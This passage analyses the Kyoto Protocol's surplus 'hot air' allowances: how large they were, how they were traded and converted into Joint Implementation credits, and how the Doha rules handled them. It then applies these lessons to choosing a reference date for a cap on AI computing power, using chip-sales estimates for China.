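Russia and Ukraine's combined surplus was therefore about 8.0 billion tonnes, still nearly twice the forecast. One reason is that Victor and colleagues counted only carbon dioxide from fuel, while the treaty also covered carbon dioxide from other sources and gases such as methane and nitrous oxide. Their baseline for the two countries was about 3.0 billion tonnes a year, and the treaty's was 4.2 billion, 40 percent more. The other reason is that emissions in 2008–2012 averaged 38 percent below the 1990 level, compared with the 27 percent projected in Scenario B.

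Each reason explains about half of the gap. Applying the forecast fall of 27 percent to the wider baseline raises the surplus from 4.1 billion to 5.7 billion tonnes, and then using the deeper fall in emissions raises it to 8.0 billion. Making the changes in the opposite order gives the same two figures. This calculation treats emissions of the other gases as changing in proportion to carbon dioxide, which is roughly true for Russia. A UNFCCC review puts Russia's base-year carbon dioxide emissions at 2,499 million tonnes, about 75 percent of its total, and a later one puts the share at 72 percent in 2012.

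The forecast was much further off for Ukraine than for Russia. It implied a Ukrainian surplus of about 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a third of the country's final surplus for all gases. Victor and colleagues divided the regional total in fixed shares, which gave both countries the same percentage fall, but Ukraine emitted 57 percent less than its allowances permitted and Russia 33 percent less.

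### How much of the 2008–2012 surplus was hot air

Some of the 8.0 billion tonne surplus could in principle have come from efforts to cut emissions. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) estimated the hot air for all 36 countries that took part in the full period. As a group, these countries had promised to cut emissions to 4 percent below base-year levels, and they ended up 24 percent below.

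Morel and Shishlov used the former communist countries' emissions in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference, as a stand-in for business as usual. They counted any fall that had already happened by then as hot air. It came to 2.22 billion tonnes a year, or 18.5 percent of the 36 countries' base-year emissions. A target that accounted for this fall would have been a cut of 22.5 percent instead of 4 percent. By this measure, hot air explains nearly all of the 20-point difference between the promised and actual cuts.

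In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) used the final data to put the group's total surplus at 2.4 billion tonnes a year and the hot air at 2.2 billion. Credits for forests and other land added 0.4 billion, so hot air and land credits together exceed the total surplus. Shishlov and colleagues also calculated that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the surplus by about 1 billion tonnes a year, leaving more than half of it.

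Using 1997 emissions avoids the need for a forecast and fits the question of what negotiators could have corrected at Kyoto. But Morel and Shishlov apply the formula only roughly, because they subtract 1997 emissions from base-year emissions rather than from allowances. The former communist countries' allowances were on average about 2 percent below base-year emissions, so subtracting from allowances gives roughly 2.1 billion tonnes of hot air a year instead of 2.2 billion.

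A more serious problem is the assumption that emissions would have stayed flat after 1997. Morel and Shishlov's figures imply that the former communist countries emitted about 3.55 billion tonnes in 1997, and by the official count they averaged 3.57 billion a year in 2008–2012. Under that assumption, these countries made no effort to cut emissions and their entire surplus was hot air. But some of the surplus was earned if their economies would otherwise have pushed emissions up.

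The evidence on industry doesn't settle how much of the surplus was unearned. Between 1990 and 2010, according to Morel and Shishlov, industrial output in these countries fell by 15 percent and direct industrial emissions by 45 percent. Most of the fall in emissions therefore came from lower emissions per unit of output. But companies replace wasteful Soviet-era equipment to save money, and improvements they would have made anyway count as business as usual.

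The method also misses the financial crisis. Annual emissions from industrialised countries, including the United States and Canada, fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. A recession lowers business-as-usual emissions, as the Soviet collapse did, and creates hot air wherever they fall below a country's allowances. Hot air can therefore appear ten years after negotiations end, even if the base year was chosen perfectly.

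### Germany: part luck, part policy

Germany's emissions fell partly because East German industry shrank and modernised after reunification in 1990, and partly because German governments introduced dozens of environmental measures. Eichhammer, Boede and colleagues (2001) tried to separate the two effects for the years 1990 to 2000 in *Greenhouse gas reductions in Germany and the UK*.

For reunification, they estimated how much carbon dioxide the two halves of Germany would have emitted in 2000 if the Berlin Wall had not fallen. Emissions are economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output, so they needed an assumption about each:

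- From 1990 to 1995, output in both halves grows at the average rate of the 15 EU members.
- Over the same years, emissions per unit of output in the West follow their actual path. In the East, they continue the East German trend of 1985–1989.
- From 1995 to 2000, growth rates in both halves match those of the united Germany, on the assumption that the effects of reunification had levelled off.

These assumptions give 992.5 million tonnes for 2000. Actual emissions, adjusted for the weather, were 887.6 million, so reunification accounts for a reduction of about 105 million tonnes. Faster growth after reunification added 10 million tonnes, and lower emissions per unit of output removed 115 million.

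The East's lost output was therefore not the main cause. By 1994 its economy was larger than in 1990, but its emissions in 1995 were 43 percent lower. Lignite, a soft and very polluting coal, had dropped from 69 to 38 percent of the East's energy supply.

Eichhammer and colleagues added up estimates for individual policies, such as guaranteed prices for renewable electricity (10.6 million tonnes), and found a total saving of 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Policies on the other greenhouse gases saved about 57 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 26 million tonnes of that came from waste rules that reduced methane from landfills, and about another 26 million came from a deal with the country's two makers of adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, to capture nitrous oxide.

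| Reduction in 2000, million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Reunification | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 105 (60%) | 71 (40%) |
| All Kyoto gases | 113 (47%) | 127 (53%) |

The percentages are less exact than they look. Eichhammer and colleagues obtained the total reduction by adding the two estimates together, so the shares would add up to 100 percent even if both estimates were wrong. The result also depends heavily on how fast East German emissions per unit of output would have fallen without reunification. Assuming a decline one percentage point a year faster between 1990 and 1995 would shrink the estimated effect of reunification by roughly 15 million tonnes, or a seventh. Some reductions may also be counted twice. The method counts 7.8 million tonnes from a programme to renovate eastern housing as an effect of policy, but the programme also helped to lower the East's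 emissions per unit of output, which the method credits to reunification.

Some reductions are hard to classify as earned or unearned. *Germany-a pioneer on earthen feet?* (Michaelowa, 2003) attributes a relevant share of the fall in emissions to huge public investment in eastern infrastructure, which was government policy but happened because of reunification. Reductions from policies that predate the Kyoto Protocol are also hard to classify. Eichhammer and colleagues credit policy with cutting 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 56 million of which came from measures introduced before 1997. Most of these cuts would probably have happened without the Protocol, so they are unearned if business as usual means a world without it, but they count as effort if it means a world without climate policy.

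Under the second definition, Germany had no hot air, because the 21 percent cut it accepted within the EU had already offset its gain from reunification. It received 974 million allowances a year and emitted an average of 941 million tonnes. Adding back the 127 million tonnes that policy had saved by 2000 gives business-as-usual emissions of about 1,069 million tonnes, well above its allowances. Business as usual includes the effect of reunification, which would have happened without any climate policy.

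Under the treaty's 8 percent cut, it would have received 1,134 million allowances a year, about 65 million of them hot air. The 65 million is a rough upper estimate, since policies adopted after 2000 probably saved more.

Britain was similarly lucky when it opened its energy markets to competition and power companies switched from coal to gas. Eichhammer and colleagues estimate Britain's emissions reduction in 2000 at 156 million tonnes and attribute 73 million of those, or 47 percent, to these changes.

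### Errors to expect

Most emissions forecasts for the Soviet economies were too high. Victor and colleagues give three possible reasons: some forecasters started from years before 1990, when emissions were higher; most reported no results before 2010; and those who did look at the short term underestimated the recession. Their own middle scenario was lower than most, but actual emissions were lower still. Governments negotiating for allowances also have a reason to predict a strong recovery, because a higher business-as-usual forecast makes the same allocation look less generous.

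**Revised inventories.** A country's past emissions are an estimate, and officials can revise them after the targets are fixed. Under a 0 percent target, each extra tonne in the base year brings five more allowances, one for each year of the commitment period. Russia's 1990 emissions had long been estimated at 2.99 billion tonnes. According to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, revisions raised that figure by 333 million tonnes, which adds almost 1.7 billion allowances over the period. Several experts Reuters contacted had not heard about the change. A spokesman for the UN climate secretariat said expert reviewers had scrutinised it closely.

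The effect of a revised base year on the surplus depends on whether later years are revised too. During the UNFCCC review of Russia's figures, the base-year estimate rose from 3,216 million to 3,323 million tonnes, while the estimate for 2004 fell from 2,152 million to 2,126 million. The difference between the two years grew by 134 million tonnes. Over five years, a change of that size exceeds Poland's entire surplus. The reviewers also noted "considerable gaps" in the Russian inventory. The UNFCCC review of Ukraine's figures lowered the base-year estimate by about 4.5 million tonnes and the 2004 estimate by 1.4 million, so the difference shrank slightly.

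Methane leaks from pipelines and mines are harder to measure than fuel use, which leaves sales and customs records. Victor and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Reilly and others which suggested that counting all the greenhouse gases could shrink the former Soviet surplus by nearly 60 percent, mainly because of methane. They doubted the result, partly because it rested on American cost data. The official accounts support their doubts, since Russia's emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide fell by roughly a quarter, and including them made the surplus larger.

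Estimates for forests are even less certain. For the late 1980s and early 1990s, they ranged from a net uptake of 184 million tonnes of carbon a year by Russian forests to a net release of 69 million. Victor and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 1,000 million tonnes over five years, nearly as much as the surplus in their middle scenario. At the end of 2014, according to the UNFCCC, Russia nevertheless held 478 million extra units for carbon absorbed by its land, equal to about 9 percent of its surplus.

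Victor and colleagues suggested limiting trade to emissions that countries could measure reliably, which at the time meant carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. That would have excluded more than a quarter of Russia's base-year emissions, including those with the weakest data.

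## What became of the Kyoto surplus

By the end of 2012, countries with Kyoto targets held about 13 billion more AAUs than they needed. The surplus would raise emissions only if someone used it, so the harm depended on who wanted to buy it and what the rules allowed.

### Demand after the American withdrawal

Forecasters had expected the United States to be by far the largest buyer. In *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, Löschel and Zhang (2002) modelled the 2010 market with and without the United States, based on each region's cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions. They estimated the hot air in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union at about 1.3 billion tonnes a year. The table gives three of their cases, converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

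| | Price per tonne of CO₂ | Allowances sold, million a year | Sellers' revenue, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in, free competition | $11 | 1,770 | 19.8 |
| United States out, free competition | 0 | 1,090 | 0 |
| United States out, sellers form a cartel | $18 | 460 | 8.3 |

In the model, when the United States took part in the market, buyers wanted more allowances than the hot air could supply, so sellers also made real cuts of almost 500 million tonnes and sold the allowances this freed up. Without the United States, the remaining buyers needed only 1.1 billion tonnes a year, which was less than the hot air alone, so the price fell to zero and no country had any reason to cut emissions.

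The sellers could avoid this outcome by holding allowances back. Hot air costs nothing to supply, so a cartel earns the most by selling until the revenue from one more sale equals the revenue lost by lowering the price of all the others. If demand fell in a straight line from 1,090 million tonnes at a price of zero to nothing at $38, the cartel would do best to sell half that amount at $19 a tonne. Demand in the model curves below that line, so the cartel sells somewhat less, at $18. The cartel also helps the climate by keeping about 630 million tonnes of hot air a year off the market, so buyers have to cut emissions instead.

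Other modellers reached similar results. Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues (2003), in *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol*, report that in most studies Russia and Ukraine did best by selling about half of their hot air, at $5 to $16 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They add that Russia could save allowances for later, which would be profitable if it expected their price to rise faster than the rate of interest. But Russia also exports oil and gas, and buyers burn less of both when they cannot get allowances, so holding allowances back lowers Russia's income from fuel. Even so, in one of their two models restraint was well worth it once the United States had left. Careful timing of sales raised Russia's gains from trading up to 2040 from $147 billion to $267 billion, compared with a rise from $389 billion to $411 billion if the United States had stayed.

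All of this assumes that buyers care only about the price. Persson and Azar (2003), in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, doubted that the EU, Japan and Canada would pay billions of dollars for allowances that reduced no emissions, and they were right about this. Russia held back far more than half. It stayed out of the AAU market altogether, for what Point Carbon calls domestic political reasons, so it earned nothing from holding back.

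### The EU's proposed ceiling

The trading limits that the EU proposed in 1999 applied to sellers as well as buyers, and they covered project credits as well as allowances. Paltsev (2000), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, quotes the formula. Over the five years, a buyer could acquire no more than the higher of two amounts:

- 5 percent of the average of its assigned amount and five times its base-year emissions
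- half of the gap between its assigned amount and five times its emissions in any one year from 1994 to 2002

For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and has a target of 92 percent would have an assigned amount of 460 million tonnes for the five-year period. If it emitted 110 million tonnes in its highest year, the first limit would be 24 million and the second 45 million, so it could buy up to 45 million. If its emissions were heading for 120 million tonnes a year, it would be 140 million short over the period and would have to cut at least 95 million at home.

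A seller was subject to the first limit only. For Russia that works out to about 831 million allowances and for Ukraine 230 million, roughly an eighth of the surplus they eventually had. Either kind of country could exceed its ceiling if it proved it had made larger cuts through domestic action since 1993. This exception would have let countries sell what they had earned, but applying it required estimating business-as-usual emissions. Paltsev left it out of the model, reasoning that nobody could verify such cuts.

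In the main scenario of Paltsev's model, which still included the United States, the ceiling raised the price from $25 to $38 per tonne of carbon dioxide but barely changed world emissions. When allowance trading was unrestricted, the former Soviet countries made deep emissions cuts so they could sell more allowances. The ceiling removed that incentive, and some carbon-intensive industry moved to those countries from places with tighter limits.

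But the main scenario assumed a strong recovery, with only about 0.4 billion tonnes of hot air a year in the former Soviet Union. The low-growth scenario had 1 billion tonnes a year, and in it the ceiling reduced world emissions by about 840 million tonnes a year, or 3 percent. That scenario was the closest to what happened, but it was still too optimistic about the former Soviet economies. It put emissions 28 percent below the 1990 level, whereas emissions in Russia and Ukraine averaged 38 percent below. The ceiling would probably have done more good than Paltsev concluded, at least if the United States had been a buyer.

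The EU gave up the ceiling after the United States withdrew. The agreement governments reached in Bonn in July 2001 requires only that domestic action be "a significant element" of each country's effort, and it sets no figure for this.

### The reserve each seller had to keep

The treaty's trading rules did include a different limit, which required every seller to keep a "commitment period reserve" of allowances in its registry. This was meant to stop a government from selling allowances it would later need, spending the money and then missing its own target. According to Point Carbon, the reserve was the lower of 90 percent of the country's assigned amount and five times the emissions in its most recent reviewed inventory.

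For a country with no surplus, the 90 percent limit usually applies, and it can sell at most a tenth of its allowances. For a country with a large surplus, the emissions limit is lower and applies instead. Country B from the earlier example receives 360 allowances a year for five years, or 1,800 in total, and emits 300 tonnes a year. Ninety percent of its allowances is 1,620, but five times its annual emissions is 1,500. It can therefore sell 300 allowances, which equals its hot air.

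The table applies both limits to Russia and Ukraine, using their average emissions in 2008–2012. The last column shows what they could have sold if negotiators had written "higher" instead of "lower".

| Million allowances | Surplus | Most it could sell under the EU's ceiling | Most it could sell under the reserve | The same, if the reserve were the higher amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,430 | 831 | 5,430 | 1,662 |
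| Ukraine | 2,605 | 230 | 2,605 | 460 |

So the reserve guarded against overselling but did nothing about hot air. Sellers also had to have a reliable system for measuring their emissions, and this requirement stopped more sales than the reserve could have. Ukraine, Romania and Lithuania temporarily lost the right to trade because of problems with their emissions reports.

### Reluctant buyers and Green Investment Schemes

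Governments first sold AAUs in 2008. By September 2012 they had sold 314 million in 56 deals, according to Point Carbon. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin 2015) puts the final figure at about 450 million, which is less than 4 percent of the surplus.

The volume was low partly because companies could not use AAUs in the EU's emissions trading system, the largest carbon market. That left governments and Japanese companies as the only buyers. They negotiated each deal separately, often for months, and kept the terms confidential. Japanese companies bought about 37 percent of the total, and the governments of Japan and Spain were the other main buyers.

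Some governments also hesitated to buy from countries known for a large surplus, according to anecdotal evidence cited by Kollmuss and colleagues. The pattern of sales is consistent with this. Russia and Ukraine held nearly two-thirds of the surplus, but the EU's newer members made about 85 percent of the sales, and the Czech Republic alone accounted for a third.

To make their allowances more acceptable, sellers offered Green Investment Schemes, in which the selling government promised to spend the revenue on cutting emissions or on other environmental projects. Neither the treaty nor any other common rule governed these schemes, and each contract set its own terms. Every known AAU sale up to 2012 included such a scheme.

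Whether such a scheme makes up for the hot air depends on the price. If all the money goes to projects that would not otherwise have happened, then

*tonnes cut per allowance sold = price of an allowance ÷ cost of cutting a tonne*

Suppose the projects cut emissions for €20 a tonne. An allowance sold at €10 pays for half a tonne of cuts, while its buyer emits a full tonne more. An allowance sold at €2 pays for only a tenth of a tonne. Each tonne cut also leaves the seller with another spare allowance, so the benefit lasts only if the seller never sells it.

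The price buyers paid fell from €14 in the autumn of 2008 to about €10 in 2009, when sales peaked at 140 million units. It was around €6 by late 2011 and below €2 by mid-2012. Some sellers told Point Carbon that prices were getting too low to finance credible projects, and some refused to sell because a questionable deal might put off European buyers. Low prices therefore discouraged sales, but only by governments that cared about the reputation of their schemes.

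Ukraine's scheme shows that a promise meant little without common rules. Ukraine made two large sales in 2009. The next government accused its predecessor of spending the money on pensions, which the predecessor denied. Point Carbon reports that political scandals and a five-month trading suspension over irregularities in Ukraine's emissions reports hurt the country's chances of selling more.

Buyers' scruples were not the only reason the surplus went unsold. The recession after 2008 lowered emissions almost everywhere, and cheap project credits covered much of the remaining need. By September 2012, Point Carbon found only 11.5 million tonnes of unmet demand against a surplus of 13.1 billion, excluding Canada, which had withdrawn. Even willing buyers would have had little use for more AAUs by then.

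### How surplus allowances became project credits

Companies in the EU could not use AAUs, but they could use credits from Joint Implementation, a Kyoto mechanism that rewarded individual projects in countries with targets. A company in Ukraine might capture a waste gas and receive one emission reduction unit (ERU) for each tonne it was judged to have saved. To avoid counting the same tonne twice, the host government had to create each ERU by converting one of its own AAUs.

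This exchange was meant to deter governments from issuing ERUs for savings that would have happened anyway. Suppose country B has exactly 300 allowances for its 300 tonnes of emissions, and it issues 20 ERUs to a factory for such savings. Country A buys the ERUs and emits 20 tonnes more. B now has 280 allowances and must cut another 20 tonnes, so total emissions stay the same. If B starts with 360 allowances instead, it still has 340 after the exchange, which is more than enough for its emissions. It makes no further cuts, and total emissions rise by 20 tonnes.

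About 95 percent of ERUs came from countries of this second kind. Kollmuss and colleagues include a country in this group if its emissions in 2003–2007, before the commitment period began, averaged more than 20 percent below its target. Hosts could also choose Track 1, under which they approved their own projects and issued the credits without international review. Track 1 accounted for 97 percent of all ERUs.

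Governments issued most of the credits late. They had issued 128 million ERUs by the end of 2011, 203 million by August 2012 and almost 872 million by March 2015. Ukraine issued almost 60 percent of them and Russia about 30 percent. Meanwhile, the price fell from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.10 in early 2013. Credits at that price could hardly pay for a new project, but selling them still brought in some money for allowances that had no other use.

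In a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Kollmuss and colleagues examined how many of these credits stood for real savings. They drew a random sample of 60 from the 642 registered projects and programmes, designed to represent host countries, project types and approval procedures in proportion to their expected savings. They assessed whether each project was "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the credits. They compared its start date with the date its owners applied for credits, and checked any claims that it was unprofitable without credits, faced obstacles or was uncommon in its industry.

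| Claim that the project was additional | Share of credits |
|---|---|
| Not plausible | 73% |
| Questionable | 12% |
| Plausible | 15% |

Only 43 percent of the projects by number had implausible claims, so these projects were larger than average. The researchers describe their verdicts as subjective and based on limited public information. With 60 projects, a few large ones can also shift the percentages a good deal.

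A closer look at the six largest project types supports the result from the sample. The largest type, with 26 percent of all ERUs, consisted of 78 Ukrainian projects to stop heaps of coal waste from catching fire, mostly by removing the coal left in them. Almost all of these projects had been running for at least four years when Ukraine registered them in 2012. Together, their claims imply that they produced about 30 percent of Ukraine's coal, which is very unlikely. Russian projects to use gas that oil fields would otherwise burn off had similar problems. Most of their credits came from projects that had started six to nine years before an auditor reviewed them.

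Projects to destroy nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, most of them in the EU, did much better. Destroying the gas saves plant owners no money, so they had no reason to do it without the credits or a legal requirement.

The surplus gave governments an opportunity to issue bad credits, but not all of them took it. Kollmuss and colleagues had serious concerns about more than 80 percent of the ERUs from Russia and Ukraine, but they rated 70 percent of Poland's as high quality, even though Poland also had a large surplus. Germany, which had no large surplus, scored 97 percent. Ukraine was fairly open about its projects, so publishing the paperwork was not enough to prevent bad credits. Project owners chose and paid the auditors who checked their claims, and under Track 1 auditors faced no penalty for poor work.

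The study concludes that Joint Implementation may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Multiplying 872 million credits by 73 percent, and then by the 95 percent that came from countries with a large surplus, gives a similar figure of about 605 million. The estimate assumes that countries would otherwise have met their targets through cuts at home. If they had bought other doubtful credits instead, Joint Implementation made less difference. The estimate also assumes that Russia and Ukraine could never have used the converted allowances later, which now looks like a safe assumption.

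The timing of the extra emissions is also uncertain. Companies in the EU's trading system used more than 560 million ERUs, and Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that about 400 million tonnes of the extra emissions occurred there. But that market already had too many allowances. As Point Carbon explains, a company that handed in an ERU kept an EU allowance, which it could save for use after 2012. Much of the increase in emissions would therefore have come later, and only if companies eventually used the allowances they had saved.

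Joint Implementation turned nearly twice as many surplus allowances into usable ones as direct sales did, without the scrutiny that AAU deals attracted. The EU's abandoned ceiling would have limited this because it also covered project credits. Russia's roughly 260 million ERUs were well within its limit of 831 million, but Ukraine's roughly 500 million were more than twice its limit of 230 million. Ukraine would have had to prove that the savings were real to sell the excess.

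### The Doha rules

The Protocol let countries carry over all their unused AAUs to the next commitment period. This was meant to reward countries for cutting more than they had promised, but it also covered hot air. Targets for the second period, which was to run from 2013 to 2020, were already loose. Point Carbon calculated that, once project credits were counted, the countries likely to take part would have 3.6 billion more allowances than they needed. Full carry-over would raise that to 16.2 billion. Even the strictest targets on offer would have left a shortage of only 2 billion, which the carried-over surplus could have covered six times over.

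In 2003, Persson and Azar recommended that governments agree early on strict targets for later periods and let countries save allowances for those periods. In their model, countries then cut emissions sooner and saved the allowances. Governments instead waited to settle the later targets and the rules for saving allowances until Doha in December 2012, the last month of the first period. By then the surplus already existed, and the countries holding it were ready to defend it.

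Cancelling the whole surplus was difficult even for the EU. Poland refused to give up its share, and the EU could not take a common position without Poland. Cancellation also posed a technical problem, because companies in the EU's trading system could carry over about 1.5 billion unused EU allowances, each of which had a matching AAU in a government's account. If the AAUs had been cancelled and companies had later used the allowances, member states might have had to buy replacement AAUs.

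The compromise had four main parts, as Carbon Market Watch and Kollmuss and colleagues describe it:

- **Own use.** A country with a target for the second period could use its old surplus to meet that target.
- **Purchases.** A country could buy old surplus from others only up to 2 percent of its own first-period allocation.
- **Participation.** A country without a second-period target could not sell to those that had one.
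- **New targets.** If a country's new target gave it more allowances than it would need at its average emission level of 2008–2010, it had to cancel the difference.

The limit on purchases was strict. Countries had received about 57.6 billion AAUs for the first period. If all of them had joined the second period and bought as much as the limit allowed, they would have bought about 1.15 billion, less than a tenth of the surplus. The limit hardly mattered, because the EU, Japan, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco declared that they would not buy any of the surplus. The participation rule excluded Russia, the largest holder, which had already said it would not take a second target.

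The fourth part dealt with the cause of hot air by replacing 1990 with recent emissions:

*allowances cancelled = new allocation − 8 × average yearly emissions in 2008–2010*

The 8 is the number of years in the second period, and the rule cancels nothing if the result is negative. Ukraine had offered a target of 76 percent of its 1990 emissions, worth about 5.6 billion allowances. Its recent emissions were about 42 percent of the 1990 level, equivalent to 3.1 billion allowances. The rule would have removed the difference of 2.5 billion, almost as many as Ukraine's entire surplus from the first period.

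Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw from the second period, mainly because of this rule. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus protested that the conference president had declared the package adopted over their objections. In June 2013, in a dispute over how such decisions were made, they blocked the work of one of the UN's main climate negotiating bodies throughout a two-week session in Bonn.

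Ukraine could not easily argue that the rule left it no room to recover. Kollmuss and colleagues note that it would have had to tighten its target to 42 percent of its 1990 level to use its old surplus. With that target, it would have had 3.1 billion new allowances and roughly 2 billion old ones left after its sales. Together these would have covered annual emissions of about 69 percent of the 1990 level until 2020, whereas its emissions averaged 43 percent in 2008–2012. Ukraine mostly stood to lose a second surplus. Belarus had a better case because its first-period target had never taken effect, so it had no old allowances to draw on if its economy grew, and because the new reference years included a global recession.

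The Doha rules were the first to separate two uses of a surplus that Kyoto had combined. A country could keep its allowances in case its own emissions grew, but it could sell very few of them. The rules had almost no chance to work, because the amendment containing them needed ratification by three-quarters of the treaty's members and took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was supposed to govern.

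### The leftover allowances after 2020

The surplus remained after the market for it had disappeared. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets?* (2019) counted 14.1 billion first-period AAUs remaining that December, nearly all in government accounts. Russia had 5.1 billion and Ukraine 4.0 billion. Ukraine's figure is too high to be surplus alone. It roughly equals the country's whole allocation minus what it had sold or converted, which suggests that Ukraine had not yet handed in any allowances for its 2008–2012 emissions. Excluding the 2 billion needed to cover those emissions, the true surplus was about 12 billion.

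The Doha rules put these allowances in a special reserve account without cancelling them. The rules did not say what would happen to the account after 2020, when countries would begin to work towards their targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Most governments and experts thought that AAUs had no meaning outside the Kyoto Protocol. They saw AAUs as a way of measuring compliance with one treaty, not as property that a country could keep after the treaty's targets ended.

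Australia disagreed and planned to count its Kyoto surplus towards its Paris target for 2030. Its surplus came less from economic collapse than from the loose target and the land-clearing clause it had obtained in Kyoto. Carbon Market Watch calculated that the second period would add 376 million surplus allowances. Other governments objected, and in December 2020 Prime Minister Scott Morrison said Australia would not need the surplus to meet its target.

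Governments settled most of the remaining questions in Glasgow in November 2021, when they adopted rules for trading under the Paris Agreement. Units that countries trade towards their targets must represent emission cuts made from 2021 onwards, which excludes AAUs and ERUs. The one exception is that countries may use credits from Kyoto's separate mechanism for projects in developing countries towards their first Paris targets, if the project was registered in 2013 or later.

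New hot air has also appeared under the Paris Agreement, which has no common reference date and lets each country set its own target. Carbon Market Watch cites estimates that between 50 and 73 countries set first targets above their business-as-usual emissions. The estimated excess for 2021–2030 is 18.7 to 28.3 billion tonnes, more than the entire Kyoto surplus. Russia again has the largest share, about a fifth.

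## Choosing a reference date for a cap on computing power

The Kyoto surplus arose because emissions in the former Soviet Union fell after 1990, whereas computing power has grown. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). Almost every holder therefore owns far more today than on any past date, so an early reference date would seem to leave everyone short of allowances.

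### How a growing holder can end up with a surplus

Under Kyoto's own rule, everyone would indeed be short. Suppose governments gave each holder 100 percent of what it had at the end of 2023. The world had bought about 1.57 million H100e of AI chips by then, and about 20 million two years later. To permit the 2025 total, the target would have to be about 1,270 percent of the 2023 figure. Negotiators would more likely fix the size of the cap first and then divide it by shares. With a share rule, a holder has spare allowances whenever

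*holdings now ÷ holdings at the reference date < cap ÷ world total at the reference date*

If the cap is 20 million H100e and the reference date is the end of 2023, each holder gets allowances equal to 12.7 times its holdings on that date. Anyone whose holdings grew less than 12.7-fold in the following two years gets more allowances than it has chips. Russia's surplus required an economic collapse, but a chip holder can end up with a surplus just by adding chips more slowly than the rest of the world.

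China has done that. US export controls have kept Nvidia from selling its best chips there since October 2022, so the company designed the A800, the H800 and later the H20 as restricted versions for the Chinese market. Huawei makes its own AI chips, the Ascend series. The table adds up all of these from Epoch AI's sales data, using cumulative sales as a stand-in for the installed base. The cap of 20 million would freeze the world total at its end-of-2025 level.

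| Reference date | World total, million H100e | Chips made for China, million H100e | China's share | China's allowances, million | Allowances minus end-2025 holdings, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.57 | 0.15 | 9.8% | 1.97 | +0.88 |
| End of 2024 | 6.88 | 0.48 | 7.0% | 1.39 | +0.31 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 1.09 | 5.4% | 1.09 | 0 |

(Epoch AI's table is incomplete for the last quarter of 2025 and adds up to 18.1 million. The figure of 20 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.)

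China's holdings grew sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, but China would still have 0.88 million spare allowances with the 2023 date. The cap equals the world total, so other holders would be short by the same amount and would have to buy China's spare allowances or switch off that much computing power. At Epoch AI's estimated prices for the B200 and B300, Nvidia's main chips of 2025, hardware with that capacity costs about $13 billion to $15 billion. Nobody knows what an allowance would cost, because no market for allowances exists.

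With the 2023 date, tightening the cap to about 11 million H100e would remove China's surplus and would require the world to give up 45 percent of the computing power it had at the end of 2025.

The surplus might also be short-lived, because a growing holder would normally keep acquiring chips. China's holdings in the table grew 2.3-fold during 2025. At that pace it would need all 1.97 million allowances within about nine months, and after that it would be as short of allowances as everyone else. China's surplus could last a full five years, as Russia's did during the commitment period, only if something such as export controls kept it from getting more chips.

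### What the Chinese figures leave out

The data for early dates are thin, and small gaps in them can make a large difference to allowances. Before the 2022 controls, Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership. The table above omits these chips, which come to only 19,000 to 37,000 H100e. Adding them to China's count for 2023 would give the country another 240,000 to 470,000 allowances.

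The effect is so large because the cap is 12.7 times the world total at the end of 2023. Each H100e counted under one party instead of another on that date shifts 12.7 allowances between them. Under Kyoto, an extra tonne in a country's base year added only about five allowances.

The 2023 total also leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers them only from 2024. It therefore includes none of Huawei's Ascend chips. If those three companies had sold as much in all of 2023 as they did in the first quarter of 2024, China's share at the end of 2023 would be 11.1 percent instead of 9.8 percent.

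Smuggled chips have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and press reports about chips that went missing on the way to other buyers, and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Nearly all the chips in this estimate arrived in 2024 and 2025, so they add to what China holds now but not to its 2023 share.

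| China with an end-2023 date and a cap of 20 million | Allowances, million | Holdings at end of 2025, million H100e | Difference, million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made for China only | 1.97 | 1.09 | +0.88 |
| Adding A100s from before the controls | 2.20 to 2.44 | 1.10 to 1.12 | +1.10 to +1.32 |
| Adding smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.97 | 1.38 | +0.59 |
| Adding smuggled chips, middle estimate | 1.97 | 1.75 | +0.22 |
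| Adding smuggled chips, high estimate | 1.97 | 2.69 | −0.72 |

If the middle estimate for smuggled chips is included, China's share was 9.8 percent at the end of 2023, 9.3 percent at the end of 2024 and 8.7 percent at the end of 2025. In that case the date hardly matters for China, and much of the apparent decline in its share comes from counting only the chips it obtained legally. The treatment of smuggled chips could easily shift more allowances than the choice between 2023 and 2025.

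### The largest American owners

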